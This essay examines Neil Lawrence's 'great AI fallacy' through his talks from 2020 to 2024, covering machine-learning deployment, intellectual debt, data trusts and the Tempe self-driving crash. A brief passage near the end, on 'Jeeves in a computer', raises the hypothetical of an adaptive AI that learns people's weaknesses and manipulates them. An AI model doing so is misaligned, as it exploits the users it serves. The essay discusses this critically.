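# Neil Lawrence's "great AI fallacy": the belief that AI will adapt to people

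## The 2020 talk: what the fallacy is and why Lawrence thinks people believe it

The "great AI fallacy" is Neil Lawrence's name for the belief that artificial intelligence will adapt to people, unlike earlier waves of automation, which made people adapt to them. Automation here means having a machine do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. By "fallacy" Lawrence means a mistaken expectation about a technology, not an error in formal logic.

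Lawrence is professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge and was previously director of machine learning at Amazon. He wrote *The Atomic Human* (2024), a book on how human intelligence differs from machine intelligence, and has a company, Trent AI.

Lawrence devoted a talk to the idea on 21 April 2020, *The Great AI Fallacy*, a webinar for the Cambridge Network, a business association. The phrase is at least two months older. His notes for *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer* (2020), a lecture at Cambridge's engineering department on 14 February, open with a section on the fallacy in nearly the same words. They also discuss radio headlines from that Wednesday, so he probably wrote them that week. He may not have delivered the section aloud, because he often reuses passages from earlier notes. He probably didn't start using the phrase much before 2020, because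 in both sets of notes he introduces it as a name he is only starting to use, and his notes for a talk in May 2019 contain most of the supporting arguments without it.

### The claim and its parts

Lawrence wrote on the webinar's slides that automation forces humans to adapt, and that "we serve". He stated that people can automate only by systematising a task and controlling its environment. In his view, AI promises to be the first wave of automation that adapts to us, but it will not fulfil that promise with current systems design.

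Lawrence gave no historical examples to support his premise that automation makes people adapt, but they are easy to find. In a 2025 Gresham College lecture, the economist Daniel Susskind described how the Industrial Revolution turned lucrative crafts such as hand weaving and candle making into low-skilled work. A hand weaver who took a job tending a power loom worked at the loom's pace and did whatever the loom could not. The premise is a fair description of factory work, but it has exceptions, because some machines have been adapted to their users. The usual example is the graphical interface on computers.

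Lawrence calls the promise that AI will be different "implicit". He quotes nobody who makes it, but finds it in the way people talk about AI and a "fourth industrial revolution", so it is hard to check how many people believe it, or how firmly.

In the abstract, Lawrence wrote that he sees no evidence for the promise that AI will adapt to people. This describes the situation in 2020 and puts the burden of proof on those selling AI. In the conclusion, he went further and predicted that people will have to adapt even more than before. Missing evidence can't support that prediction, but Lawrence also had a reason to think that automation always makes people do the adapting.

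### Controlled surroundings

To automate a task, a designer has to specify its inputs, its outputs and what counts as success. Anything outside the specification can make the machine fail, so the designer also tries to stop the surroundings from varying. Lawrence (2019) had explained in *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap* why this is hard to avoid. Engineers look for the smallest set of components that will do the job, so a water pump, for instance, has a single route through it. Living things, by contrast, have a lot of redundancy, because organisms that could not cope with a changed environment died out. To build a machine that never failed, a designer would have to foresee every way it could fail, and outside a controlled setting "almost everything is a corner", a rare case that nobody planned for. Most automated systems therefore run in factories or on rails.

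A train needs no steering because the track fixes its path, but people have to adapt by keeping off the track, waiting at crossings and travelling where the line goes. In Lawrence's office example, from a century ago, "computers" were people, often women, who worked out mathematical tables such as logarithms. Their work was already a series of repetitive, well-defined steps, and the first "automatic computers" took it over.

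Software can behave oddly in uncontrolled surroundings even if nothing is broken. Lawrence's nine-year-old picked up his phone and asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a trillion to the power of a thousand, minus one. Siri began reciting about thirty minutes of nines, and the only way to stop it was to force the program to close. The user had to find a way round software that was working as designed.

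Lawrence could imagine a driverless car on a highway, but found it harder to picture one in the centre of Naples, Kampala or Delhi. Driverless taxis have since reached the streets of cities such as San Francisco, though within areas that their operators map in advance. Machines need a less controlled environment than they did in 2019, but they still need some control.

### Watt's governor

Lawrence's main historical example in the webinar notes is the centrifugal governor, which Matthew Boulton and James Watt used to regulate the speed of their steam engines. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. As it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. Less steam gets in, so the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. Before the governor, an operator had to adjust the valve by hand, because an engine running too fast could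 destroy itself. Lawrence counts the governor as an early example of artificial intelligence because it senses and acts, though he concedes that few people today would call it that.

Lawrence describes two differences between the governor and modern AI. The governor is a physical part of the engine it regulates, and people set its parameters by hand (the weight of the balls, the length of the linkages, the limits on their travel), while a modern system's parameters come from data. In the same notes he calls the governor "an early machine learning device", which contradicts the second difference, since the governor never learned anything.

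The physical connection matters to Lawrence because it lets the operator see when something has gone wrong. If a saboteur broke the linkage between the balls and the valve, the operator would see the break on starting the engine and could repair it before running the engine. Lawrence (2024) returned to this point in *The Atomic Human*, a talk that shares its title with his book, and contrasted the governor's direct sensing of speed with digital feedback, which involves abstract measurements, delays and hidden failures.

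The governor is a poor example, though, of automation making people adapt. It adjusts to the engine rather than to people, but the operator does not have to adapt to it either, because it removes a tedious duty and adds no new routine to learn. The example does support the claim that automation needs controlled surroundings. The governor senses one quantity and moves one valve, both in the same machine, so the machine provides the controlled surroundings and people do not have to.

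Lawrence's slides do not distinguish between needing controlled surroundings and needing people to provide the control. Automation may need the first without the second, depending on what the task includes. A steam engine's task includes a shaft and a valve, but a hiring decision or a hospital rota involves mostly people, so the inference from "the surroundings must be regular" to "people must be regular" looks much stronger there. Lawrence might reply that the mill hands who worked to the engine's steady speed did adapt, but he does not make that argument in the notes.

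### The embodiment factor

Lawrence's other argument, about the difference between people and computers, predates the name of the fallacy by three years. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defined an agent's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. A desktop computer that does ten billion calculations a second and has a connection of a billion bits a second has a factor of about 10. For a person, he divided an estimate of the calculations needed to simulate a whole brain, more than a billion billion a second, by roughly 100 bits a second for talking or reading, and got about 10<sup>16</sup>. He admitted that the brain's computing power is hard to estimate and used the simulation estimate as a proxy.

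In talks, Lawrence expresses the ratio as the time it would take to report everything computed in one second. He measures information in bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a bit as the information gained from learning the result of one fair coin toss, and put the average English word at about 12 bits. A speaker at 160 words a minute therefore conveys 1,920 bits a minute, which Lawrence rounds to 2,000. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, wrote a memoir by blinking after a stroke left him able to move only one eyelid. Each word took two minutes, so he conveyed 6 bits a minute. Lawrence argues that everyone is in Bauby's position to some extent, because people think far more than they can ever say.

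Lawrence uses the Met Office's weather supercomputer in Exeter as a stand-in for the brain. He says in the webinar notes that it does 16 billion billion calculations a second. If each calculation counts as one bit, reporting one second of them at 2,000 bits a minute would take about 15 billion years. An ordinary computer does around 100 billion calculations a second. It could report them in under two minutes over the connection of 60 billion bits a minute that Lawrence described in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2023).

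Lawrence's figure for the Met Office supercomputer's speed is about a thousand times too high. Freiberger (2014), in *Why the Met Office needs a £97m supercomputer*, put the speed at more than 16,000 trillion calculations a second, and the Met Office put it at more than 14,000 trillion. Lawrence's figure of one bit per calculation is too low, which partly offsets this error. As he noted in 2017, a calculation typically works on a 64-bit number.

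| Calculations in one second | Bits per calculation | Time to report them at 2,000 bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion billion (webinar notes) | 1 | about 15 billion years |
| 1 billion billion (Lawrence's table) | 1 | about 1 billion years |
| 16,000 trillion (Freiberger) | 64 | about 1 billion years |
| 16,000 trillion (Freiberger) | 1 | about 15 million years |

The results in Lawrence's table match none of these. The table gives 5 billion years for the speaker and 15 trillion for Bauby, a ratio of 3,000, although Bauby communicated only about 330 times more slowly. Completing the calculation in the notes for both gives 15 billion and 5 trillion years, so the 5 and the 15 may have been swapped. Lawrence (2026) was still showing the same table to an audience in Bedford in July 2026.

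The contrast still holds. If both sides are counted in the same way, using the Met Office machine's real speed, the person still needs nearly five trillion times as long as the computer. Even if the estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by a factor of a million, the gap would be enormous.

It is less clear what the contrast measures. The two minutes is the time the computer needs to send one second of its work to another computer. People take in words at about the rate they produce them, so at 2,000 bits a minute the same computer would need some 95 years to send that information to a person. That helps to explain why people find it hard to follow how computers reach decisions, but the bottleneck is human and would exist with any machine.

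Lawrence's argument from the ratio is roughly that because people can say so little of what they think, they rely on models of one another to fill in the rest. Drivers who flash their headlights at a junction are giving way in Britain but coming through in Italy, and other drivers know which from context. Computers have always had plenty of bandwidth and never needed such models, so they have no rich internal picture of who we are and are not tuned to respond to us as we are to each other. As an example, he said a computer could not understand the depth of the six-word story often credited to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn".

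The weak step in the argument is inferring that computers have no model of people because they never needed one. They did not acquire one through the pressure that shaped human minds, but they might acquire one another way, such as by learning from what people have written. Lawrence had already allowed for something like this in 2019, when he wrote that nothing prevents engineers from emulating human intelligence on the basis of data. He thought the result would still be a different kind of intelligence, as a plastic plant differs from a living one. He may well be right, but a machine can adjust to a person without being like one. Language models can now explain the six-word story on request. The embodiment factor shows that computers differ from us and gives a reason why they would not adapt to us automatically, but it does not show that they cannot adapt.

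### Why people believe it, and what businesses do as a result

Lawrence uses the same argument to explain why people misunderstand AI. People depend on guessing at other minds, so they also attribute moods and motives to their dogs, cats and cars, and assume that computers share human objectives and limits. In the webinar notes, Lawrence uses this to explain why people fear AI as a more powerful version of themselves. It would also explain why people expect AI to adapt to them, because someone who thinks of a program as a kind of colleague will expect it to make allowances as a colleague would. The term "artificial intelligence" adds to the confusion because, as he observed in 2019, it makes people think that computers do things the way we do. He illustrated the February 2020 lecture notes with the image of a 1930s manservant who adapts to his employer's day.

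Lawrence complains that this expectation has led businesses to put aside the "calibrated skepticism" they need to deploy data-driven decision-making safely, though he says the technology has real benefits for society. This is presumably because managers who expect a system to adapt see no reason to ask what they would ask about ordinary software, such as how staff will have to change their work and what happens to cases that do not fit. Lawrence adds that many of the techniques came from academic laboratories, far from any real deployment, so their inventors had not been forced to ask these questions either.

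Lawrence supports the charge with a rhetorical question, asking how else we can explain the suspension of sensible business judgment. He cites no company, survey or budget. Firms may instead buy AI because their competitors are buying it, or because a vendor has oversold its accuracy, while fully expecting to reorganise their staff around it. Knowing whether companies set aside less money for retraining and redesigning work when a product is labelled as AI would help distinguish these explanations. Lawrence's point is a sensible warning to buyers, but his explanation of their behaviour is a conjecture.

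### "Yet"

Lawrence hedged the claim in two places on the slides. He wrote in the conclusion that AI "will not (yet) adapt to the human", and he said that the promise fails "with current systems design". Both phrases imply that the obstacle is engineering, which can change. The claim is therefore compatible with the shift of emphasis in his 2025 talks, and machines that adapted later would not by themselves prove him wrong about 2020.

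In the abstract of his 2019 talk, Lawrence distinguished two gaps between artificial and natural intelligence: one that better systems design could close and a more fundamental one that "may never be overcome". The webinar notes include both, but he does not say which one keeps AI from adapting to people. "Yet" is the right word if the problem is fragile systems that need controlled surroundings, but it is too hopeful if, as the embodiment argument suggests, the problem is that computers have never lived under human limits. On the closing slide he favored the engineering explanation, writing that for now humans must adapt to the machine and that good design is "more important than ever".

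## What the 2020 talk recommends for deploying machine learning

If people will have to adapt to a machine, its designers should work out before release what people will have to do differently. Lawrence spent much of the webinar on how to do this. He divides the work into decomposition, data and deployment, a scheme from his 2018 blog post *the 3ds of machine learning systems design*.

In an invented example, a lender decides on loans using three pieces of software, each maintained by a separate team. An income estimator adds up the payments into an applicant's bank account. A risk model uses that total to predict whether the applicant would repay, and an approval service approves or rejects the loan based on the prediction.

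### Decomposition

Most jobs people do are too messy to specify as a whole. Lawrence therefore asks designers whether they can break a decision into repetitive sub-tasks with clear inputs and outputs, and whether a mathematical function can represent each one. He calls this "pigeonholing", and it may include filtering out exceptional cases before they reach the model. He thinks companies argue too much about which type of model to use and too little about whether they have given it the right task.

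A model is suited to predicting repayment from income, because the lender has records of past borrowers. It is not suited to deciding what to do about an applicant whose income stopped for six months while she nursed a parent. Either a member of staff handles her case or she has to make it fit the form. By choosing the sub-tasks, the designers decide how much she will have to adapt, possibly without noticing that they are doing so.

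The parts don't stay independent once they are running. If engineers deploy a weak component, the components downstream come to compensate for its errors. Lawrence's course notes *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* give the example of a driverless car that relies on its detection of the road surface to detect cyclists. When engineers improve the road detection, the cyclist detection gets worse because it had learned to work with the quirks of the old version.

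The lender has the same problem. Its income estimator counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as income, so it overstates everyone's earnings by 25%. The risk model was trained on these inflated figures, so it accepts applicants for a certain loan if their estimated income is at least £2,500, which corresponds to an actual income of £2,000. The two errors cancel out, and the lender makes sensible decisions.

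Engineers could train all the parts of a system together to get the best final result. Lawrence accepts that this can improve performance, but it also makes the system harder to take apart, interpret and change. His only answer to this trade-off is to keep monitoring the system after release.

### Data

Computer security depends on keeping code separate from data, so that nobody can change what a program does by feeding it a carefully chosen input. Machine learning breaks this rule by design, because a model's behaviour comes from data its programmers did not write.

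Lawrence explains the risk by comparing data from elsewhere to a USB stick that a software engineer finds on the ground. The engineer somehow knows that the stick holds one piece of code that would solve a business problem, and possibly some malicious code. The safest course is to leave it alone. If a manager insists on using it, the engineer would study the code as carefully as if debugging it, record each discovery and how they made it, extract the useful piece and monitor it once it was running. Lawrence thinks companies should treat data from elsewhere the same way, because whoever collected it had other purposes in mind. Data also keeps changing, as if someone were still editing the code on the stick.

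The analogy overstates the danger in one respect, since malicious code can take over a computer while bad data usually just produces bad decisions. But the analogy does fit the effort that data requires. Data scientists tell Lawrence they spend about 80% of their time acquiring and cleaning data, yet many companies prefer to hire people who work on models. He wants the team that produces the data to clean it once, at the source, so that the teams that use it don't each have to repeat the work.

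In the loan example, the lender's mistake about transfers arose because the banks recorded transactions to produce statements, not to measure anyone's income.

### Deployment

Programmers run regression tests to check that a change to the code has not broken something that used to work. A model can go wrong even when its code has not changed, because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. In his February 2020 lecture, Lawrence compared this to a sell-by date, and noted that a widely used model can go out of date sooner because it changes the behaviour it was trained to predict. Using a model can also limit the evidence available to it, as when a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

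Suppose the income team discovers the double counting and corrects it. A courier who earns £2,200 a month then applies for the loan. Last month the estimator would have put her income at £2,750 and the lender would have accepted her. Now the estimator gives the correct figure, £2,200, and the risk model, which is still calibrated to inflated figures, turns her down, even though the lender's experience shows that £2,000 is enough. The correction has made the estimator more accurate but the whole system worse.

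### Technical and intellectual debt

Companies divide software among teams to reduce how much people have to explain to each other. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need so much explanation. With separation of concerns, a team of perhaps four to ten people builds one component and needs to know only what goes in and what should come out.

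The team that builds a component usually maintains it too, so it has a reason to limit technical debt. This is the extra maintenance a company faces later when it rushes out a basic product to test the market. But no team has the job of understanding how all the components work together. Lawrence calls the result intellectual debt, a term he takes from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Lawrence sums up technical debt as being unable to maintain a system and intellectual debt as being unable to explain it.

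Many companies rely on one long-serving engineer who remembers how everything fits together. Lawrence calls this person Lancelot, after King Arthur's most trusted knight. Colleagues check every change with Lancelot, who becomes overloaded and eventually loses track too. Unlike a bridge builder, a software manager can't see the state of the project by looking at a physical structure.

Zittrain sees the main difficulty in individual models that nobody can interpret, whereas Lawrence worries more about how components interact, especially when a team reuses one for a purpose its designers never considered. Lawrence thinks engineers can handle an uninterpretable model if they know what it is for, for instance by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, his notes for a November 2020 talk, he argues that a system made of fair and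 explainable models may not be fair or explainable itself. His confidence about single models is more convincing for a risk model with a dozen inputs than for a language model that answers open-ended requests.

The courier now asks why the lender refused her. The income team can show that its estimates have become more accurate, the risk team has not changed its model, and the approval team has not moved its cut-off, but none of this explains the refusal. Lawrence warned of this in February 2020, when he wrote that none of the engineers maintaining a system may know which inputs affect its final decisions. An appeal is unlikely to help her if nobody can find the mistake. She has to adapt to the machine, but nobody can tell her what it requires, so she can only guess what to change before applying again.

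### The remedies

Progression testing extends regression testing to a changing world. Engineers keep running statistical checks on the live system and add new ones as people find new uses for it. The lender might compare each week's income estimates and refusals with those from the period when the risk model was trained. After the correction, estimates would drop by a fifth and refusals would rise, which should set off an alarm. An ordinary regression test would not catch the problem, because the new code works as intended. But the lender could not tell from the alarm alone whether its software had changed or its applicants had become poorer.

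To find the cause, engineers need to know where each figure came from. In most large systems, the code inside each component requests data from other components, so tracing a decision means reading several teams' code. Lawrence proposes a data-oriented architecture, in which each component publishes its results as a stream of data and declares which streams it uses. A component may not keep hidden information, so even the values a model has learned must be declared as an input. A program can then trace the courier's refusal back to the income estimates. Better still, the income team could have checked who relied on its figures before correcting them.

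Lawrence's team at Amazon, led by Tom Borchert, built the programming language Milan for this purpose. It consists of a formal notation (an algebra) for the relationships between data streams, a library for writing programs in the language Scala, and a compiler that turns those programs into applications for Apache Flink, a system for processing live data. The notation matters most because engineers cannot connect two components without recording the connection in it, so the map of the system should stay up to date. The lender could use the map to find everything that affects refusals and generate tests for it.

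Lawrence also suggested that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, might use such a record to check automatically whether Facebook's systems complied with the law, without the company revealing how they worked. A regulator would still need a way to confirm that the record was complete.

Lawrence's last remedy is to use models to monitor other models. The simplest kind of monitor flags unusual values in a data stream. A more ambitious kind is an emulator, a statistical model that imitates another model or a chain of them. The lender could build an emulator of the path from bank transactions to decision and use it to test whether the courier would have got the loan with the old income estimates. She would have, which reveals the mismatch, and the lender can retrain the risk model on the corrected figures. However, an emulator is itself a model and will probably be least reliable for unusual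 applicants, who most need an explanation.

### Whether this makes a system adapt to its users

These methods would have found and repaired the courier's problem. Retraining also lets a model adapt to changes in the population, but that does not mean the system adapts to her. If she were paid in cash, a lender with perfect records would still refuse her, though it could tell her why. That explanation would be an improvement, because she could appeal and the lender might then accept other evidence of income. But a person at the lender would have to decide to make that change.

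Someone also has to choose what the tests measure. A lender that checks only its profits will have a well-monitored system that serves the lender. Lawrence had warned in February 2020 that badly designed systems would neither accommodate people's needs nor explain their decisions, but his technical proposals mainly address explanation.

Milan could carry feedback once an organisation had collected it, but it could not make managers ask for feedback or act on it. Lawrence's later slides for *Data First Culture* (2024) come closer to addressing that problem. They list the fallacy alongside two British failures, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software and the health service's Lorenzo patient-record system. The common causes on the slides include ignoring local needs, weak feedback from the people doing the work and too little contact with users.

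### What became of the methods

Research since the webinar supports Lawrence's view that deployment is difficult. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), he, Andrei Paleyes and Raoul-Gabriel Urma reviewed problems reported in fields including manufacturing, banking and space exploration. Case studies like these can show that problems arise in many industries, but not how often.

There is less evidence for his preferred architecture. *An Empirical Evaluation of Flow Based Programming* (2022), which Lawrence co-wrote, acknowledged that the best way to implement it was still an open question. Earlier proposals, including his own, had used different methods and had not clearly compared them with modern software engineering. *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues, 2023) then surveyed deployed systems to see how far they followed data-oriented principles.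 *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, a 2026 set of slides by the survey's lead author, Cabrera Jojoa, reports that most did so only in part. Their builders had adopted the principles to cope with heavy demands for data rather than to explain decisions to the people affected.

Milan itself does not seem to have caught on. In January 2024 the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 38 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 21 copies made by other developers. Nobody had updated the main code since April 2023. These figures don't include any private use inside Amazon, but a language meant to become a shared standard needs outside users. Borchert himself had described a rival, Apache Beam, as much more mature.

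Progression testing has caught on better, though seldom under that name. Lawrence said in 2020 that the best teams already did it, and cloud companies now sell tools for it as "model monitoring" or "drift detection". The slides for *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* apply similar ideas to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software. They recommend giving every model and agent a named owner and a version number, pausing when inputs look unfamiliar, and recording inputs, tools and approvals. A record of who had changed the income estimator, and why, would have considerably shortened the lender's search.

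In the newest work, Cabrera Jojoa presented DOAgent, a software library in which agents communicate only through shared records. Each record can show who created it, which earlier records it drew on and which team is responsible. In a demonstration, several agents explored a small grid, each seeing only part of it. A separate program then used the records to work out which agent had discovered which squares and which moves were wasted, without looking inside any agent. Lawrence wanted this kind of tracing in 2020, but in the demonstration every event was recorded and success was easy to count. A lender has neither advantage, since some of what matters about an applicant never enters its data.

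## 2022 to 2024: control and accountability

Lawrence's 2020 advice was for engineers and their managers, but he addressed his 2022 public lecture at the Cambridge Festival, *Artificial Intelligence: Reclaiming Control*, to the people affected by automated decisions. He described the fallacy in nearly the same words as before but drew a different consequence from it. People who hand decisions to machines depend on those machines to "accommodate our needs", he wrote in his notes, and they lose control of what happens to them if they don't understand how the machines work.

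On the slides, Lawrence wrote that much current technology "makes us a tool of the AI". One of his examples was his own phone. He would pick it up to check his next appointment, get distracted by another application and end up reading something on the internet, having forgotten why he picked the phone up. An application designed to maximise the time he spent on it would be working as intended.

### Two kinds of fairness

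Lawrence distinguished two kinds of fairness that people want from a decision about them. The first, *p*-fairness or procedural fairness, means that the rules are clear to everyone and hard to cheat, as in sport. He linked it to formal equality of opportunity. The second, *n*-fairness, reflects society's judgement about how people may have been disadvantaged, for instance by their upbringing. He linked it to substantive equality of opportunity.

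In the 2023 Strachey Lecture at Oxford, Lawrence applied the distinction to university admissions. A rule that admits everyone with certain grades is *p*-fair. A tutor who weighs an applicant's grades against the difficulties she has faced aims for *n*-fairness. The two conflict because a rule with enough exceptions to cover every life history would be too complicated for most people to follow. Lawrence thinks either kind alone would produce a dystopia, and that the right balance depends on the decision. A football match needs more *p*-fairness than the distribution of welfare benefits does.

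Societies usually deal with the conflict by giving important decisions to trained professionals, such as judges and doctors. A judge can take account of subtle differences between cases, and the public can accept the result because people feel they understand other people. Lawrence calls this a "marvellous resolution", but he argues that it fails for machines because nobody has an intuitive sense of what drives them. He concluded in 2023 that consequential decisions must always have "humans in the loop", meaning that people take part in making them.

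This argument is weak because people may not understand each other as well as they feel they do. Lawrence himself says that a human being "seems simple to other humans". An admissions panel may be no better than a computer model at giving the real reasons for its choices. Lawrence also accepts that professionals are often biased or poorly trained.

Lawrence takes a better argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that targets and processes were eroding professional duty. When Lawrence interviewed her for a Royal Society report on machine learning, she told him that people could not trust a machine. He thinks this is because a machine has no place in society, so it cannot have duties and nobody can hold it to account. The notes for *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* add O'Neill's alternative, "intelligent accountability", which relies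 on professional education and institutional safeguards instead of scores. Lawrence's argument would still apply if models produced better explanations of their decisions than panels do, because an explanation does not make anyone answerable for the decision.

### Three proposals

The 2022 lecture proposed three remedies, each supported by a Cambridge project. The first was to equip users better, which the Accelerate Programme does by teaching researchers in other fields to use machine learning in their work. The second was to develop better standards for building AI systems, which continued the engineering work of 2020. The third was to create data intermediaries, organisations that give people a say in how others use their data.

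Lawrence favours a kind of intermediary called a data trust, which he had been proposing since 2016. Members pool their rights over their personal data, and trustees manage those rights with a duty to the members alone. He took the idea from nineteenth-century land societies, whose members pooled resources for their common good. Data protection law already gives companies duties towards the people whose data they hold, but those people may not discover that a company has failed in its duties until it is too late. Lawrence said in 2023 that someone who calls Google to object to a use of their data will achieve nothing, whereas a trust could threaten to have all its members' data deleted. By then the Data Trusts Initiative was funding three pilots: a local one, one for patients who had opted out of a scheme to share GP records, and one for people in the Born in Scotland study.

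Of the three remedies, only data trusts give bargaining power to the people affected by decisions. But a trust controls only its members' data, and companies still make the decisions. If the courier in the loan example belonged to a trust, the trust could withhold her bank records, but the lender could respond by refusing anyone without records. A trust would have the most power over companies that need its members' data more than the members need the company.

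### The control stick

In the Strachey Lecture, Lawrence also gave historical examples, which the 2020 webinar had lacked. The loom and the spinning jenny required workers to come to a factory and serve the machine. Railways required passengers to arrive on time, and Britain had no uniform national time until it had railways. Lawrence said people did the adapting because, unlike the machines, they could.

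That explanation is simpler than the ones Lawrence gave in 2020, and he acknowledged that it could stop being true. He still thought the belief was a fallacy but added "maybe I'm wrong", because he could now discuss his software with a machine that seemed to adapt to him. He suggested that machines with access to human history and culture could mimic adaptation to some extent.

He also gave an example of engineers adapting a machine to people. Test pilots at Langley Field, an American aeronautics research centre, used to report that a new aircraft flew "like a brick", but engineers could not tell from this what to change. Bob Gilruth, an engineer there, worked out how an aircraft should respond to a given force on the control stick. Ten pounds of pressure should make a fighter roll at a certain rate and a bomber roll more slowly. The aircraft should also judder as it approached a stall, to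 warn the pilot. People from the same organisation later worked on the Apollo spacecraft. When Neil Armstrong moved the stick, a computer fired the thrusters, but he still controlled the things he cared about.

This is an exception to the claim that automation makes people adapt, though it supports Lawrence's view that machines don't adapt to people unless someone does the work. By his reckoning, engineers took 36 years from the Wright brothers' first control stick to describe that interface properly. Nobody has done the same for conversation with a computer, for example by measuring how the computer should express uncertainty or how easily it can manipulate people. Lawrence called for a "proving ground" where researchers could study how people use these systems. Conversation will be harder to measure than a stick that moves in a few directions. Even in his best example, people do some of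 the adapting, because pilots train for years.

### Jeeves in a computer

Lawrence returned to the fallacy in *The Atomic Human*, in a passage quoted in a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas. He says people expect "Jeeves in a computer", after the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories. He argues that the word "intelligence" implies common sense and empathy, so people imagine a flexible entity that will fit smoothly into human society. He thinks the first signs that this is possible have only just appeared, in what he calls human-analogue machines.

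In his St Andrews lectures in March 2024, Lawrence defined a "human-analogue machine" as one that has built an internal "feature space", a way of representing the world, analogous to the one people use to reason. He thought the latest large language models had such a feature space, which let them hold conversations. He hoped that these machines could help people deal with intellectual debt, since people might find it easier to form a picture of how the machines behave. But he warned of "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for software that passes as human.

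In the book, Lawrence asks how far the fallacy will continue to hold for these machines, that is, whether people will still have to adapt to them. If a machine does come to understand us and adapt to our needs, he asks, "how do we prevent it manipulating us?"

In 2020 the danger was that machines would not adapt to people. Here, a machine that adapts well is also dangerous, because knowing what someone needs helps in finding their weaknesses. Jeeves illustrates this, perhaps better than Lawrence intended, because he both anticipates Bertie Wooster's needs and manages him. Wooster rarely keeps clothes that Jeeves dislikes, for example. Readers don't mind because Jeeves usually acts in Wooster's interest, but a company's software may not serve the interests of its users.

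Ethics Unwrapped praised the book's insights but thought it unlikely to settle many of the factual questions about AI's promises and perils. That is a fair criticism of this passage, which raises the possibility that the belief will stop being a fallacy but doesn't specify what evidence would show this.

### System Zero

Since 2015, Lawrence has written about "System Zero", a simpler kind of machine that exploits data about people. In the book, he uses the name for a system that uses people's data to predict what they want, makes decisions based on those predictions and narrows what they see of the world. A social media feed, for example, records what each person responds to, predicts what will hold their attention and shows them more of it. In the Strachey Lecture, he explained that such a system uses statistics to find out how to keep people engaged, not how to tell them the truth, and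 that content confirming their prejudices works well.

Lawrence's main example is Facebook. After the 2016 American presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, dismissed the suggestion that the site had helped elect Donald Trump as a "crazy idea". After an 11-month investigation, Facebook found that the Internet Research Agency, a tool of the Russian government, had used the site to reach 126 million Americans with messages intended to help Trump and damage Hillary Clinton. Lawrence concludes that such companies "often don't understand their own systems", let alone their effects on society. The finding supports his conclusion even though it does not show that the messages changed anyone's vote, because the conclusion requires only that Facebook's managers did not know how others were using their system.

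The example also shows that "adapt" is ambiguous. A feed adjusts to each user far more closely than a loom did, so in one sense it is automation that adapts to people, but it adapts to their behaviour and may do nothing for their needs. Social media had already disproved Lawrence's claim when he made it if "adapt" means "respond", but the claim still holds if the word means "accommodate our needs", as in the 2022 notes. The mistake is then to assume that a system which responds to you is working for you. This version is easier to defend, but it depends on who owns the system and what they want from it, and the 2020 arguments about controlled surroundings and communication speeds do little to support it.

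### The Tempe crash

Lawrence's book also discusses a case in which a machine failed to identify what was in front of it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the collision from the car's data.

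| Seconds before impact | What happened in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It classified her as a vehicle again, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
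| 1.5 | It returned to "other" and planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and they relied on the safety driver to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

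Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability* quotes Lawrence's argument that the classification error alone did not cause the crash, because the car also responded badly to what he calls the "gremlin of uncertainty". He says a person confused by something in the road would have slowed down, but the computer "ploughed on". He concludes that we have built computers that make errors but neither understand nor suffer the consequences.

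Lawrence writes that the system began to brake one second before impact. According to the NTSB, the system withheld braking for that second, and even the gradual slowdown may not have started before Vasquez took over. The correction strengthens his point about hesitation, since the car delayed braking when it should have hesitated to drive on. It weakens his broader conclusion, however, because engineers chose the delay, and Uber was able to change the software after the crash without building a machine that could suffer. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

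The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed as contributing factors that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's inadequate oversight of the testing.

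Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but later charged its backup driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once the company put her in the car without a second employee.

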